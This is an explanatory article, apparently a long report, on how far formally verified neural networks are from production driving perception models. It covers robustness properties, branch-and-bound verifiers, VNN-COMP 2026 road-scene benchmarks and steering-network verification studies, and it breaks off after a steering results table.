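# How far formally verified neural networks are from the perception models in production vehicles

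## What does it mean to verify a perception network?

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. The idea comes from ordinary software, where machine-checked proofs cover a C compiler (CompCert) and an operating-system kernel (seL4). A neural network has no hand-written rules to check, so a proof has to work directly from a long chain of arithmetic whose constants were set by training.

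Cars and robotaxis use neural networks to perceive the road, which makes these networks obvious candidates for formal verification. But the networks researchers have verified are mostly small, while those in production vehicles process images from several high-resolution cameras and can be far larger. The gap between them depends on what one measures and on what a proof about an image network covers.

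### What perception networks compute

A perception network turns camera images, sometimes together with lidar or radar data, into a description of the scene that planning software can use. The simplest task is classification, which assigns one label to an image, for instance "speed limit 50" to a cropped picture of a road sign. Object detection returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on. Lane detection finds lane markings and boundaries, and free-space estimation marks out the area the vehicle could drive into.

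A car uses these outputs for different decisions. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) links lanes to lane keeping and localisation, drivable space to local planning and collision avoidance, signs to speed control, and traffic lights to right of way at intersections. A car needs most of these outputs at once. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page describes networks that process each camera separately for segmentation, object detection and depth estimation, alongside "birds-eye-view" networks that take video from all the cameras. *NVAutoNet* (2024), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents one network that takes synchronised images from several cameras and predicts obstacles, free space and parking spaces in three dimensions.

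### Testing and proof

The usual way to evaluate a perception network is to run it on examples with known answers and count the mistakes. The result holds only for those examples, and extending it to other inputs requires statistical inference, which needs very large samples when the events are rare. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, showing a significant improvement on that rate would take some 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving.

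In their own experiment, they trained small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA and rendered the view from 133 positions along a road, in clear conditions and again in fog, at night and in low sun. Testing just ten strengths of a disturbance at each position would give 10^133 combinations. One calculation on the trained weights proved a bound on the steering error at every strength and every position, in minutes on a single graphics processor. A check of the rendered conditions alone would have passed a network that steered worst at an intermediate strength.

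A proof covers only the specified set of inputs. In this case, the set contained blends between a clear image and a degraded one. It excluded rain because CARLA renders rain with a random element that such blends cannot represent.

### Local robustness

The set that researchers use most often is a small neighbourhood around one image. The interest in it comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice that nevertheless flip a network's answer. Local robustness is the property that no such change exists within a given size. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state it for a classifier N that computes one score per class and picks the highest. For an image x with class t and a perturbation radius ε, the property is:

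arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of ε lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to ε independently of the rest. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits the total change. Radii in the two norms are not directly comparable. In an image of 3,072 values, changing every value by ε gives an ℓ∞ distance of ε but an ℓ2 distance of about 55ε.

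Even a tiny radius covers a huge number of images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition of a yearly verification competition. The competition includes problems on 32 × 32 colour images with ε = 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image. Each of an image's 3,072 values can fall by one step, stay the same or rise by one step, so there are 3^3072, or about 10^1465, images within that radius of a single picture.

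The property's guarantee is still narrow. It concerns one image, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign gives no guarantee for the next. If t is whatever class the network assigned, the property can even hold around an image that the network gets wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) rules this out by requiring t to be the true label. Enlarging ε doesn't solve the problem of narrowness either. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a neighbourhood wide enough to contain a night-time version of a daytime image also contains images that no camera could form.

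Other tasks need other properties, since a detector has no single class to preserve. For a small detection network in the competition, the property is that the network still detects the same object in at least one box, with confidence above a threshold. Proving this would not rule out a shift in the box or spurious boxes elsewhere in the image.

### Proved, falsified, unsolved

One network, one property and one time limit make an instance, the unit in which researchers count results. An instance can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the property. It may falsify it, by producing a counterexample: a specific input inside the set for which the property fails. Or the time runs out, or the method gives up, and the instance stays unsolved. (Competition papers write "unsat" for proved and "sat" for falsified, because they phrase each problem as a search for a counterexample.)

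VNN-COMP awards a tool the same points for a proof as for a valid counterexample. This is fair because both are correct answers to a hard problem, but they mean opposite things to anyone who wants to use the network. A falsified instance means that the network has a known failure, which gives its developers at most an example to study. When a paper reports that a verifier "solved" 90% of its instances, readers need the split between proved and falsified instances to tell whether the network has a guarantee on nearly all of them or hardly any.

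Attack algorithms search for counterexamples by following the network's gradients towards inputs that change its answer. They are quick and often succeed, but Brix and colleagues stress that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the property holds.

### A proof by hand

A very small network is enough to show how a verifier reaches its answer. This one comes from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −2 and 2, and two neurons of the commonest kind, the ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The neurons receive

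p = x₁ + x₂ and q = −x₁ − x₂,

they put out a = max(p, 0) and b = max(q, 0), and the network's output is y = −a − b. The property to prove is y > −5.

Bound propagation computes limits on every intermediate value, layer by layer. In the simplest form, these limits are intervals. Both p and q lie in [−4, 4], so a and b lie in [0, 4], and y lies in [−8, 0]. The lower limit of −8 is below −5, so we can't tell from the interval alone whether the property fails or the bound is just loose.

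Here the bound is loose, because y can reach −8 only if a and b both equal 4, which requires x₁ + x₂ to be 4 and −4 at the same time. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats p and q as unrelated, although each is the negative of the other. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem and gives a smaller example: for 2x − x with x between 0 and 1, intervals return [−1, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. The paper's remedy is to carry formulas in the inputs through the network for as long as possible before converting them to numbers.

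To settle the toy problem, split it on the sign of p and keep hold of the fact that q = −p.

| Quantity | No split | Case p ≥ 0 | Case p ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | [−4, 4] | [0, 4] | [−4, 0] |
| q | [−4, 4] | [−4, 0] | [0, 4] |
| a | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | 0 |
| b | [0, 4] | 0 | [0, 4] |
| y | [−8, 0] | [−4, 0] | [−4, 0] |

In both cases y is at least −4, and the two cases cover every input, so this is a complete proof of the property. The property y > −3 would be false, because the input x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives y = −4. The unsplit interval [−8, 0] is too wide to prove the first property or disprove the second.

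This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the problem, splits it if the bound does not settle it, and repeats the process on each piece. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers work this way. Splitting is useful only at a ReLU whose input range straddles zero, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable. The other ReLUs are always on or always off over the whole set, so they behave as linear functions. The order of splits also matters. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) give another two-neuron network in which splitting on one neuron settles half of the problem immediately, while splitting on the other settles neither half. N ReLUs can have up to 2^N combinations of on and off, so many bad choices can make verification impractical.

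A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts both input ranges of the toy network at zero, plain interval bounds give y ≥ −4 on each of the four resulting regions, without tracking how p and q are related. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, but often inadequate for large networks.

An alternative to more splitting is to compute tighter bounds. Bunel and colleagues describe a method due to Ehlers that uses straight lines instead of intervals. If a ReLU's input runs from −4 to 4, its output never rises above the line that joins 0 at the left end to 4 at the right end. This gives a ≤ (p + 4)/2 and b ≤ (q + 4)/2. Since q = −p, adding the two gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4 without any split. However, the line overestimates the ReLU everywhere between its two ends, and in a deep network this error builds up from layer to layer until splitting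 becomes necessary again.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines the two approaches on graphics processors. It propagates linear bounds of this kind, adjusts them by gradient ascent to make them as tight as possible (the α in its name), and builds the conditions that each split adds into the bounds themselves (the β). Earlier verifiers often passed those conditions to a linear-programming solver, which *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes as more expensive and impossible to speed up on graphics processors.

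### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier decides every instance, given enough time. An incomplete one can prove some true properties but leaves others undecided, however long it runs. Interval bounds without splitting are an incomplete method. In the toy network, the property is true, but the method gives a bound of −8, which is too loose to prove it.

Adding splits does not automatically make a method complete. *Fast and Complete* (2020) shows this with a network that feeds one input, between −1 and 1, to two identical ReLUs and subtracts one output from the other, so the result is always zero. Splitting on both neurons creates four cases, two of which are impossible because identical neurons must be both on or both off. Bound propagation alone does not detect this and returns a lower bound of −1 for an impossible case, so the verifier cannot prove that the output is never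 negative. It needs an extra check that discards impossible cases.

In practice, the distinction between complete and incomplete verifiers is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one because it resolves only some of its queries, though it can resolve more with more time. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a formally incomplete method that still handles nearly all the instances in its tests. For large networks, the share of instances proved within the time limit is more informative than a guarantee that the verifier will eventually finish, since finishing could take centuries.

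### Measures of distance

The size of a neural network can be measured in several ways, and the gap between verified networks and production driving networks depends on which measure is used. The table defines six measures and applies them to VGG16, an image classifier that has been among the VNN-COMP problems since 2022.

| Measure | Meaning | VGG16 in VNN-COMP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Learned numbers stored in the network | 138 million |
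| Activations | Intermediate values computed for one input | 3.2 million in the first layer alone |
| Input resolution | Size of the image or images the network takes | 224 × 224 pixels in three colours: 150,528 values |
| Effective input dimension | Input values that the property allows to vary | From a single pixel to all 150,528 values |
| Task | What the output describes | One label for the whole image |
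| Property | What the proof would guarantee | The label survives small ℓ∞ changes |

A verifier has to bound every activation in a network, and activations can far outnumber parameters. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image, so its parameter count stays fixed while its activation count grows with the image. With 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels on a colour image, the layer stores 1,792 parameters. It computes 3.2 million activations on a 224 × 224 image and 133 million on a 1920 × 1080 camera frame.

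Each instance has its own effective input dimension, so the same network can have a different one for each property. In the steering experiment by Ghalan and colleagues, the smallest networks take an 84 × 28 colour image of 7,056 values. Adding fog changes all of these values, but the fog's strength, a number between 0 and 1, determines them all, so the effective input dimension is one. The competition has more extreme cases. Its largest lattice networks, an artificial design that takes no image, have 67 million parameters and two inputs, whereas its vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and all 3,072 of their input values may vary.

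VGG16 is a full-size vision network by parameter count, with 138 million, but it falls short of a production perception model on other measures. One 1920 × 1080 colour camera delivers 6.2 million values per frame, about 41 times as many as VGG16 takes as input, and a car has several cameras. VGG16 names the main object in a picture, whereas a driving network has to locate every vehicle, lane and kerb in view. In the easiest verification instances only one pixel may change, so a proof would guarantee that the label survives a fault in that pixel, but would not cover fog, glare or a dirty lens.

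## Which road-scene networks are in VNN-COMP, and what was proved about them?

VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same networks under the same conditions, so its results are easier to compare than those of separate papers. The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances grouped into 30 benchmarks. Going by their descriptions or names, three of the benchmarks involve road scenes: a set of traffic-sign classifiers, a traffic-sign detector and a generator of images that show a vehicle ahead. A small object detector and a benchmark named after the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace also belong in the comparison. The Collins benchmark's network has the largest input in the competition.

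### What the rules allow

The rules set no maximum parameter count or image size. The practical limits are hardware and time, and the people who propose benchmarks choose networks that fit within them.

The organisers run every tool on machines rented from Amazon Web Services. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same: one with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics card, and two with graphics cards of 16 GB and 24 GB. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026, ten of which used the 24 GB card. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the same choice of machines, time cap and voting rule for 2025.

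A 24 GB card has little memory for verifying networks on camera-sized images. A first layer applied to a 1920 × 1080 frame has 133 million activations, and storing a lower and an upper bound for each, at four bytes per bound, takes about 1 GB. Branch and bound works on many pieces of a problem at once, and each piece needs its own bounds, so about 22 pieces would fill the card and leave no room for the other layers. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN need even more memory because they also include coefficients.

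A graphics card also makes verification much faster. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that computes its bounds with a software library from the α,β-CROWN team, ran without one in 2026. It proved eight instances of the object-detector benchmark in about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN proved the same eight in about 2.2 seconds each on a 24 GB card. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples first, which may account for part of the difference.

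Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits can total at most six hours per benchmark. That allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. Two benchmarks exceeded the cap in 2026, at 11.5 and 15 hours, but neither involves roads. A tool that entered every benchmark and timed out on every instance would run for 147.5 hours. Ladner and colleagues mention the cost of these runs as a reason for publishing their evaluation software, which lets teams test on their own servers.

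An unsolved instance in the competition is one that no tool settled in minutes on a single GPU. A carmaker could run a verifier for weeks on much better hardware, but that may not help much. If each further level of splitting doubles the number of pieces, a thousand times as much computing allows only about ten more levels.

Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. A benchmark needs votes from at least half of them, and one that falls short but gets at least one vote goes into the extended track, which is ranked separately. In 2026 the regular track included the traffic-sign classifiers, the small detector and the image generator, while the extended track included the traffic-sign detector and the Collins Aerospace network. (One overview table in the 2026 report lists the classifiers and the small detector as extended, but the results count them as regular.) The vote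 affects how many tools attempt a benchmark. For example, NeuralSAT came fourth in the regular track but did not compete in the extended track.

Proposers also shrink networks before submitting them. The α,β-CROWN team made the small detector by replacing the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known model, with a much smaller network to simplify verification. The same team made its vision transformers shallower and narrower because transformers are hard to verify. The network sizes in the competition therefore partly reflect what proposers expected the tools to be able to handle.

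### What counts as proved

The competition requires more evidence for a counterexample than for a proof. A tool that reports a counterexample has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check that the property fails. They tightened this check in 2026. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed set, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it.

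A tool that reports a proof supplies nothing others can check, and its answer stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The main deterrent against false claims is the scoring, which deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a right one. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. They also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run on rounded numbers, so the result in a borderline case can differ in practice.

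In the results below, "proved" means that a verifier reported a proof and no other tool refuted it. This is weaker than the machine-checked proofs that exist for some ordinary software. Agreement between tools adds some confidence, but tools that share code or methods can make the same mistakes.

### The five benchmarks

α,β-CROWN had the best result on all five benchmarks, alone or tied with others, so the last three columns give its results for 2026.

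| Benchmark | Parameters | Image size in pixels | Effective input dimension | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers (3 networks) | 905,120 to 1,775,264 | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO, small object detector | Unknown | 52 × 52 | 8,112 if every value may vary | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO (2 networks) | About 100,000 | Unknown | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
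| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | Unknown | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator (8 networks) | 500,000 to 68 million | 32 × 32 and 64 × 64, generated inside the network | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Altogether α,β-CROWN solved 167 of the 183 instances (91%) but proved only 85 (46%).

Of the 85 proofs, 66 are for the small detector, and the other 19 concern properties in which only two or five numbers may vary. There is no proof for any traffic-sign classifier or for the Collins Aerospace network.

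The number of parameters doesn't explain this pattern. The image generators have some proofs even though they include the largest networks in the table, at up to 68 million parameters, while the far smaller traffic-sign classifiers have none.

### Traffic-sign classifiers

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed this benchmark. They trained three classifiers on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign pictures in 43 classes. They also tested two of the classifiers on Belgian and Chinese collections, using only the classes those share with the German one.

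| Image size | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | Not given | Not given |

All three networks are binarized, meaning nearly all of their weights are −1 or +1. Such networks need little memory and only simple arithmetic, which suits a cheap, low-power chip in a car. Instead of the ReLU, they use the sign function, which turns negative numbers into −1 and positive numbers into +1.

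The sign function makes bounds much looser. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −0.01 and 0.01. For a ReLU, the straight-line bound is off by at most 0.005, and the error shrinks as the range narrows. A sign neuron with the same input can output either −1 or +1, and that gap of 2 remains however narrow the range around zero is. If 100 such neurons feed the next layer with weights of ±1, simple interval arithmetic can only bound their weighted sum between −100 and 100. A verifier can split on a sign neuron, treating its two possible outputs as separate cases, but it may need to do so for many neurons.

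The property is local robustness in the ℓ∞ norm. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan drew three images at random from the German test set and posed the problem at five radii, ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The description gives no unit, but the radii fit brightness steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, where 15 steps are about 6% of the range. This gives 45 instances, each with an eight-minute limit.

α,β-CROWN falsified 36 of the 45 and left nine unsolved. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University created with the coding assistant Claude Code, falsified 22. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, falsified one. No other tool solved anything here, and no tool proved a single instance. The counterexamples were mostly easy for α,β-CROWN to find: it produced 34 of the 36 in under six seconds each.

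The published running times are not labeled by radius, but their pattern suggests which instance has which radius. The instances come in nine runs of five, and α,β-CROWN's times never increase within a run, as one would expect if each run takes one image from the smallest radius to the largest, since a larger radius leaves more room for counterexamples. If so, the tool found counterexamples for all nine images at radii of 5, 10 and 15, for eight at radius 3, and for one at radius 1. The unsolved instances would then be the other eight at radius 1 and the remaining one at radius 3.

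Calling any of these networks a verified traffic-sign classifier would be misleading. Verifiers ran on all three in 2026 and solved 80% of the instances, but in every solved instance they found that the network violated the property being checked.

A counterexample here is an artificial image in which each pixel may change independently of the others. It disproves the stated property, but it does not show that rain or a scratched lens would cause the same mistake.

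Even 45 proofs would have given only a modest guarantee, covering small neighbourhoods of nine images. Something else would still have to find the sign in the road scene and crop it. The proofs also wouldn't have addressed the 64 × 64 classifier's errors on unaltered images, where it gets 18.5% of the Chinese signs wrong.

### A small object detector

YOLO is a family of detectors that find all the objects in an image in one pass by laying a grid over the image and predicting several boxes for each cell. The version in the competition takes a 52 × 52 colour image and predicts five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, so it always outputs 845 boxes, most of which should have low confidence. Each box consists of 25 numbers that describe its position, its confidence and the class of the object. The full output is therefore 21,125 numbers, compared with 43 for a traffic-sign classifier.

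The number of parameters is unknown. The overview table in the 2026 report lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters and an effective input dimension of 1 to 308, but this entry looks like a copying mistake. A single network cannot have a range of sizes, and the figures nearly match those for NN4Sys, a benchmark about databases and video streaming (33,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs). The effective input dimension is probably 8,112, because the image has 8,112 values and the proposers describe perturbations of the image as a whole.

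With τ as the confidence threshold, the detection property reads:

for every allowed image x′, there is a box b that predicts the object with confidence above τ

The order of the two conditions matters because it allows the box b to be different for each x′. The property would therefore hold even if the detection moved from one box to another as the image changed. To falsify it, a tool has to find one image in which every suitable box fails, which is harder than making one chosen box fail. A proof rules out a detected object disappearing, which is an especially dangerous error for a detector on a road.

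The property applies to the network's raw output. The proofs do not cover the later steps in a working detector, which discard overlapping boxes and pass on a final list.

α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT both proved 64, and these were the same 64 instances. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 72, and six instances defeated every tool. Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds, against an average limit of five minutes, so these were not problems at the edge of what it could handle.

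This is the strongest positive result among the five benchmarks, and it shows that verifiers can handle a detector's more complicated output. Its strength depends on the perturbation radius, which the benchmark's description does not give. At a tiny radius, 66 proofs out of 72 would be unremarkable. The network's training also helped. Its developers trained it on attacked images, which makes a network harder to fool, and added a penalty on the size of certain values. The same team developed α,β-CROWN, but the results of the other two tools make it unlikely that the benchmark merely suits the team's own tool.

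Image size is the clearest difference from driving. A 1920 × 1080 camera frame has about 767 times as many pixels as a 52 × 52 image. Shrinking the frame to a width of 52 pixels would reduce a car 100 pixels wide to less than three pixels. A network with this input could detect a large object in the foreground, but it could not do the job of a forward-camera network on a motorway.

### The Collins Aerospace network

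The Collins Aerospace network is much closer to a real camera system in input size. Its properties let 1.2 million input values vary, about a fifth of the 6.2 million in a 1920 × 1080 colour frame. This is consistent with a 640 × 640 colour image, which has 1,228,800 values and is a common input size for object detectors. The network has 1.8 million parameters, so it is no bigger than the largest traffic-sign classifier.

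The network's task is unknown. Ladner and colleagues leave its application blank, and the organisers had not received a description when they published the report. It may be a detector, but its name makes a use in aviation more likely than one on roads. The properties are also unknown, including how far each value may change.

There are six instances, with a total time limit of six hours. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and n2v falsified all six, so the network with the highest-resolution input has no proofs. Among the networks that are certainly detectors, the largest image with a proof over the whole image is 52 × 52.

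Every property in the benchmark turned out to be false, so no tool had anything to prove, and the benchmark gives no evidence on whether a proof at this resolution is possible. Each of the six counterexamples required only one successful attack, and each attempt takes about as much computation as running the network normally, whereas a proof needs bounds that hold for all 1.2 million values at the same time. Testing whether verifiers can produce such a proof would require true properties of the same network.

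### Properties with two or five inputs

In the last two benchmarks, only a few inputs may vary, so it is practical to split their ranges. Halving every range gives 32 pieces with five inputs, but 2^8112 pieces with the small detector's 8,112 inputs.

CCTSDB-YOLO has two networks of about 100,000 parameters and two varying inputs. CCTSDB is a Chinese data set for traffic-sign detection, so these are presumably small sign detectors. The organisers had no description of this benchmark either, and it is unclear what the two inputs represent. They could be the position of something in the image or the strengths of two disturbances, and how useful a proof is would depend on which they are.

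Four tools settled all 39 instances and agreed that 11 properties hold and 28 do not. Verifiers can evidently solve problems of this form easily. But the 11 proofs cover only a two-dimensional slice of the possible images, and without a description nobody can tell whether that slice contains anything a driver would see.

The image generator is better documented. Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it to test networks that create images, which most benchmarks ignore. It has two parts joined into one network. The first part, the generator G, receives a distance d and four further numbers z that control the surroundings. It produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. The second part, E, looks at the image and estimates the distance. (It also judges whether the image looks real, but the property does not use this.)

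The property says that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If d may vary by up to r around a central value d₀, z may vary within a small range, and s is a small extra margin, it reads:

|E(G(d, z)) − d₀| ≤ r + s for every allowed d and z

The property compares the estimator's output with d₀, not d, so it allows a larger error than it may seem to. For example, if d₀ = 20 metres, r = 1 and s = 0.5, the generator may receive a distance of 19 metres and the estimator may output 21.5 metres, an error of 2.5 metres, without violating the property.

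This benchmark comes closest to a question that matters for driving, which is how far away the car in front is. A few numbers determine every change in the pixels as the vehicle comes nearer or the surroundings change, as they did for fog in the steering experiment. The eight networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some are convolutional and some use vision transformers. The generated images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

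α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight of the 21 instances and falsified 12, and one remained unsolved. The proofs hold for images that the generator can produce, and a photograph from a real camera may not be among them. The two parts can also make errors that cancel out. If the generator drew the vehicle too close and the estimator had learned to read that picture as the requested distance, the property would hold although the image was wrong. A counterexample has the same ambiguity, since it does not reveal which of the two parts is at fault.

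SobolBox's results on this benchmark show why a proof is worth having even with only five inputs. The tool treats the network as a black box. It tries many points spread evenly over the inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if those outputs satisfy it. Its author acknowledges that such answers are not sound. On the image generator, SobolBox answered all 21 instances and got two wrong, apparently by declaring properties true that other tools falsified. The two penalties wiped out its score for the benchmark. It was also credited with nine correct "proofs", one more than α,β-CROWN. By elimination, the ninth was the instance that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could not settle, and it counts as correct only because nobody refuted it.

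Whether the effective input dimension is small depends partly on how the proposers write the property. In MetaRoom, a benchmark about indoor robots, a camera moves slightly along one axis or turns slightly about another, so only one number varies in the original problem. For the competition, the proposers recorded the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement, and the property lets all 5,376 values of the 32 × 56 image vary independently within those limits. This form suits standard verifiers, but it adds many images that no camera movement could produce. α,β-CROWN still proved 93 of the 100 instances. The movements are tiny, for example a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

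## What driving networks have research papers verified outside the competition?

Outside the competition, researchers have proved properties of networks that steer from camera images, locate an object, or choose between braking and accelerating. They can build a problem around a driving task because they choose their own networks, properties and time limits. For traffic signs, the clearest case is still the competition's three classifiers, and no tool has proved a property of any of them.

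### PilotNet and its simpler copies

Steering networks suit verification because they output a single number, so a proof only has to show that this number stays between two limits. Papers usually start from PilotNet, which NVIDIA created in 2015 and 2016. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) traces the idea to ALVINN (1989) and DAVE (2006), two projects that recorded the view ahead of a vehicle together with a human driver's steering and trained a network to reproduce the steering. PilotNet was a research system, and its developers wanted to learn, among other things, whether the approach could scale to production.

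The common form of PilotNet has five convolutional and four fully connected layers, with about 250,000 parameters and about 107,000 ReLUs. Its input is a 200 × 66 colour image, and a 1920 × 1080 camera frame has 157 times as many pixels.

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) replaces a network with a simpler one that is trained to do the same job and is easier to verify. One of its test cases is DAVE-2, a PilotNet-type network with more than 80,000 neurons, which was large for the verifiers of the time. The property requires every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 2 from a test image to produce a steering angle within a target range. Earlier properties of this kind depended on the individual network, but this range is based on the steering angle recorded in the test data. Researchers can therefore check the same property on the original network and on every simplified version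 of it.

The paper also covers DroNet, a drone network that takes a 200 × 200 greyscale image and outputs a steering angle and the probability of a collision. Each output has ten properties. The steering angle must stay within 10 degrees of its original value.

A proof about a simplified network does not apply to the original. It helps only if the developers put the simplified version in the vehicle and accept any loss in driving quality.

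### Steering in a reduced space

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) simplified the set of inputs instead. They collected images and steering commands from a self-driving car on a track in the CARLA simulator, and shrank each image to 80 × 64 grey pixels, or 5,120 values. They trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into eight numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.

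The encoder turns all the images that go with a left turn into points in an eight-dimensional space. The set to verify is the convex hull of a sample of such points, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. Parameshwaran and Wang joined the decoder D to the steering network F and gave the combination to α,β-CROWN. With negative numbers for left, the property reads:

F(D(z)) ≤ 0 for every z in the left-turn region

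A second property covers right turns, and three more require the steering to stay within a band, for example between 0.1 and 0.4.

The researchers tested two steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18. NvidiaNet is apparently of the PilotNet type, and ResNet18 is a standard image network that usually has about 11 million parameters. On ordinary images, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for both networks in less than a second each. The researchers then retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or added motion blur. According to their results table, α,β-CROWN proved 45 of the 50 resulting cases. Four of the other five concern the band from 0.1 to 0.4. The paper labels a property "UNSAT" whenever the tool fails to prove it, so those five may include unsolved cases as well as falsified ones.

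Parameshwaran and Wang also ran α,β-CROWN directly on the pixels for the two turn-direction properties. It proved both in three to five seconds, about seven to eleven times as long as it took with the decoder. The decoder cut the number of inputs by a factor of 640 but the time by a much smaller factor, partly because the verifier also has to bound the decoder's layers.

The proofs in the reduced space cover images that the decoder can generate. Extending them to camera images requires assuming that the network steers almost identically on an original image and its reconstruction, with a target error of about 1%. The region they cover also comes from samples within two standard deviations of the average, so it leaves out unusual images, which are the most likely to cause problems.

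The paper's definition of the regions has a more basic problem. The text describes steering labels recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but the formula sorts images by the steering that F itself predicts. Under the formula, if F predicted a left turn for an image of a right-hand bend, the image would count as a left turn and the proof could still succeed. The proof would then show that F behaves consistently across similar images, which is weaker than showing that it steers the right way.

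### Steering between test conditions

The CARLA experiment by Ghalan and colleagues, which blended clear images with fog, night or low sun, also used simpler copies of PilotNet. The researchers trained one PilotNet-type "teacher" network for each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road. They then trained smaller "student" networks from each teacher and verified only the students. For each road, they trained one student in clear conditions and another in all four conditions.

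The student networks have three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The two highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. These counts are consistent with filters of 5 × 5, 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 pixels, which would give the students about 10,000 and 89,000 parameters. The arterial road needed larger images and larger students, with 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs.

The largest student has almost as many ReLUs as PilotNet, so the number of neurons doesn't explain why it was easier to verify. Depth probably matters more, since deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones with the same number of neurons.

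The researchers derived their property from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v and holds a steering error Δδ for T seconds, it drifts sideways by approximately

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

The simulated car drives at 32 km/h, even on the highway, and has a wheelbase of about 3 metres. T is an estimate of how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the highway drives and reused the same value on the arterial road. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin.

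For each position p along the road, Δₚ(sₚ) is the change in steering when the disturbance has strength sₚ, compared with the same network's steering on the clear image. The property limits the average over all P positions:

|(1/P) Σ Δₚ(sₚ)| ≤ 0.84° for every choice of strengths between 0 and 1

Each strength affects only its own position, so the largest possible average change is the average of the largest changes at each position. The verifier can therefore treat the arterial road's 133 positions as separate problems with one input each, which is far easier than searching every combination of strengths. It splits each range of strengths into 16 pieces, which gives 2,128 small calculations.

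| Road | Student's training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Highway | All four conditions | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Arterial | Clear only | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Not proved | Not proved | Proved |

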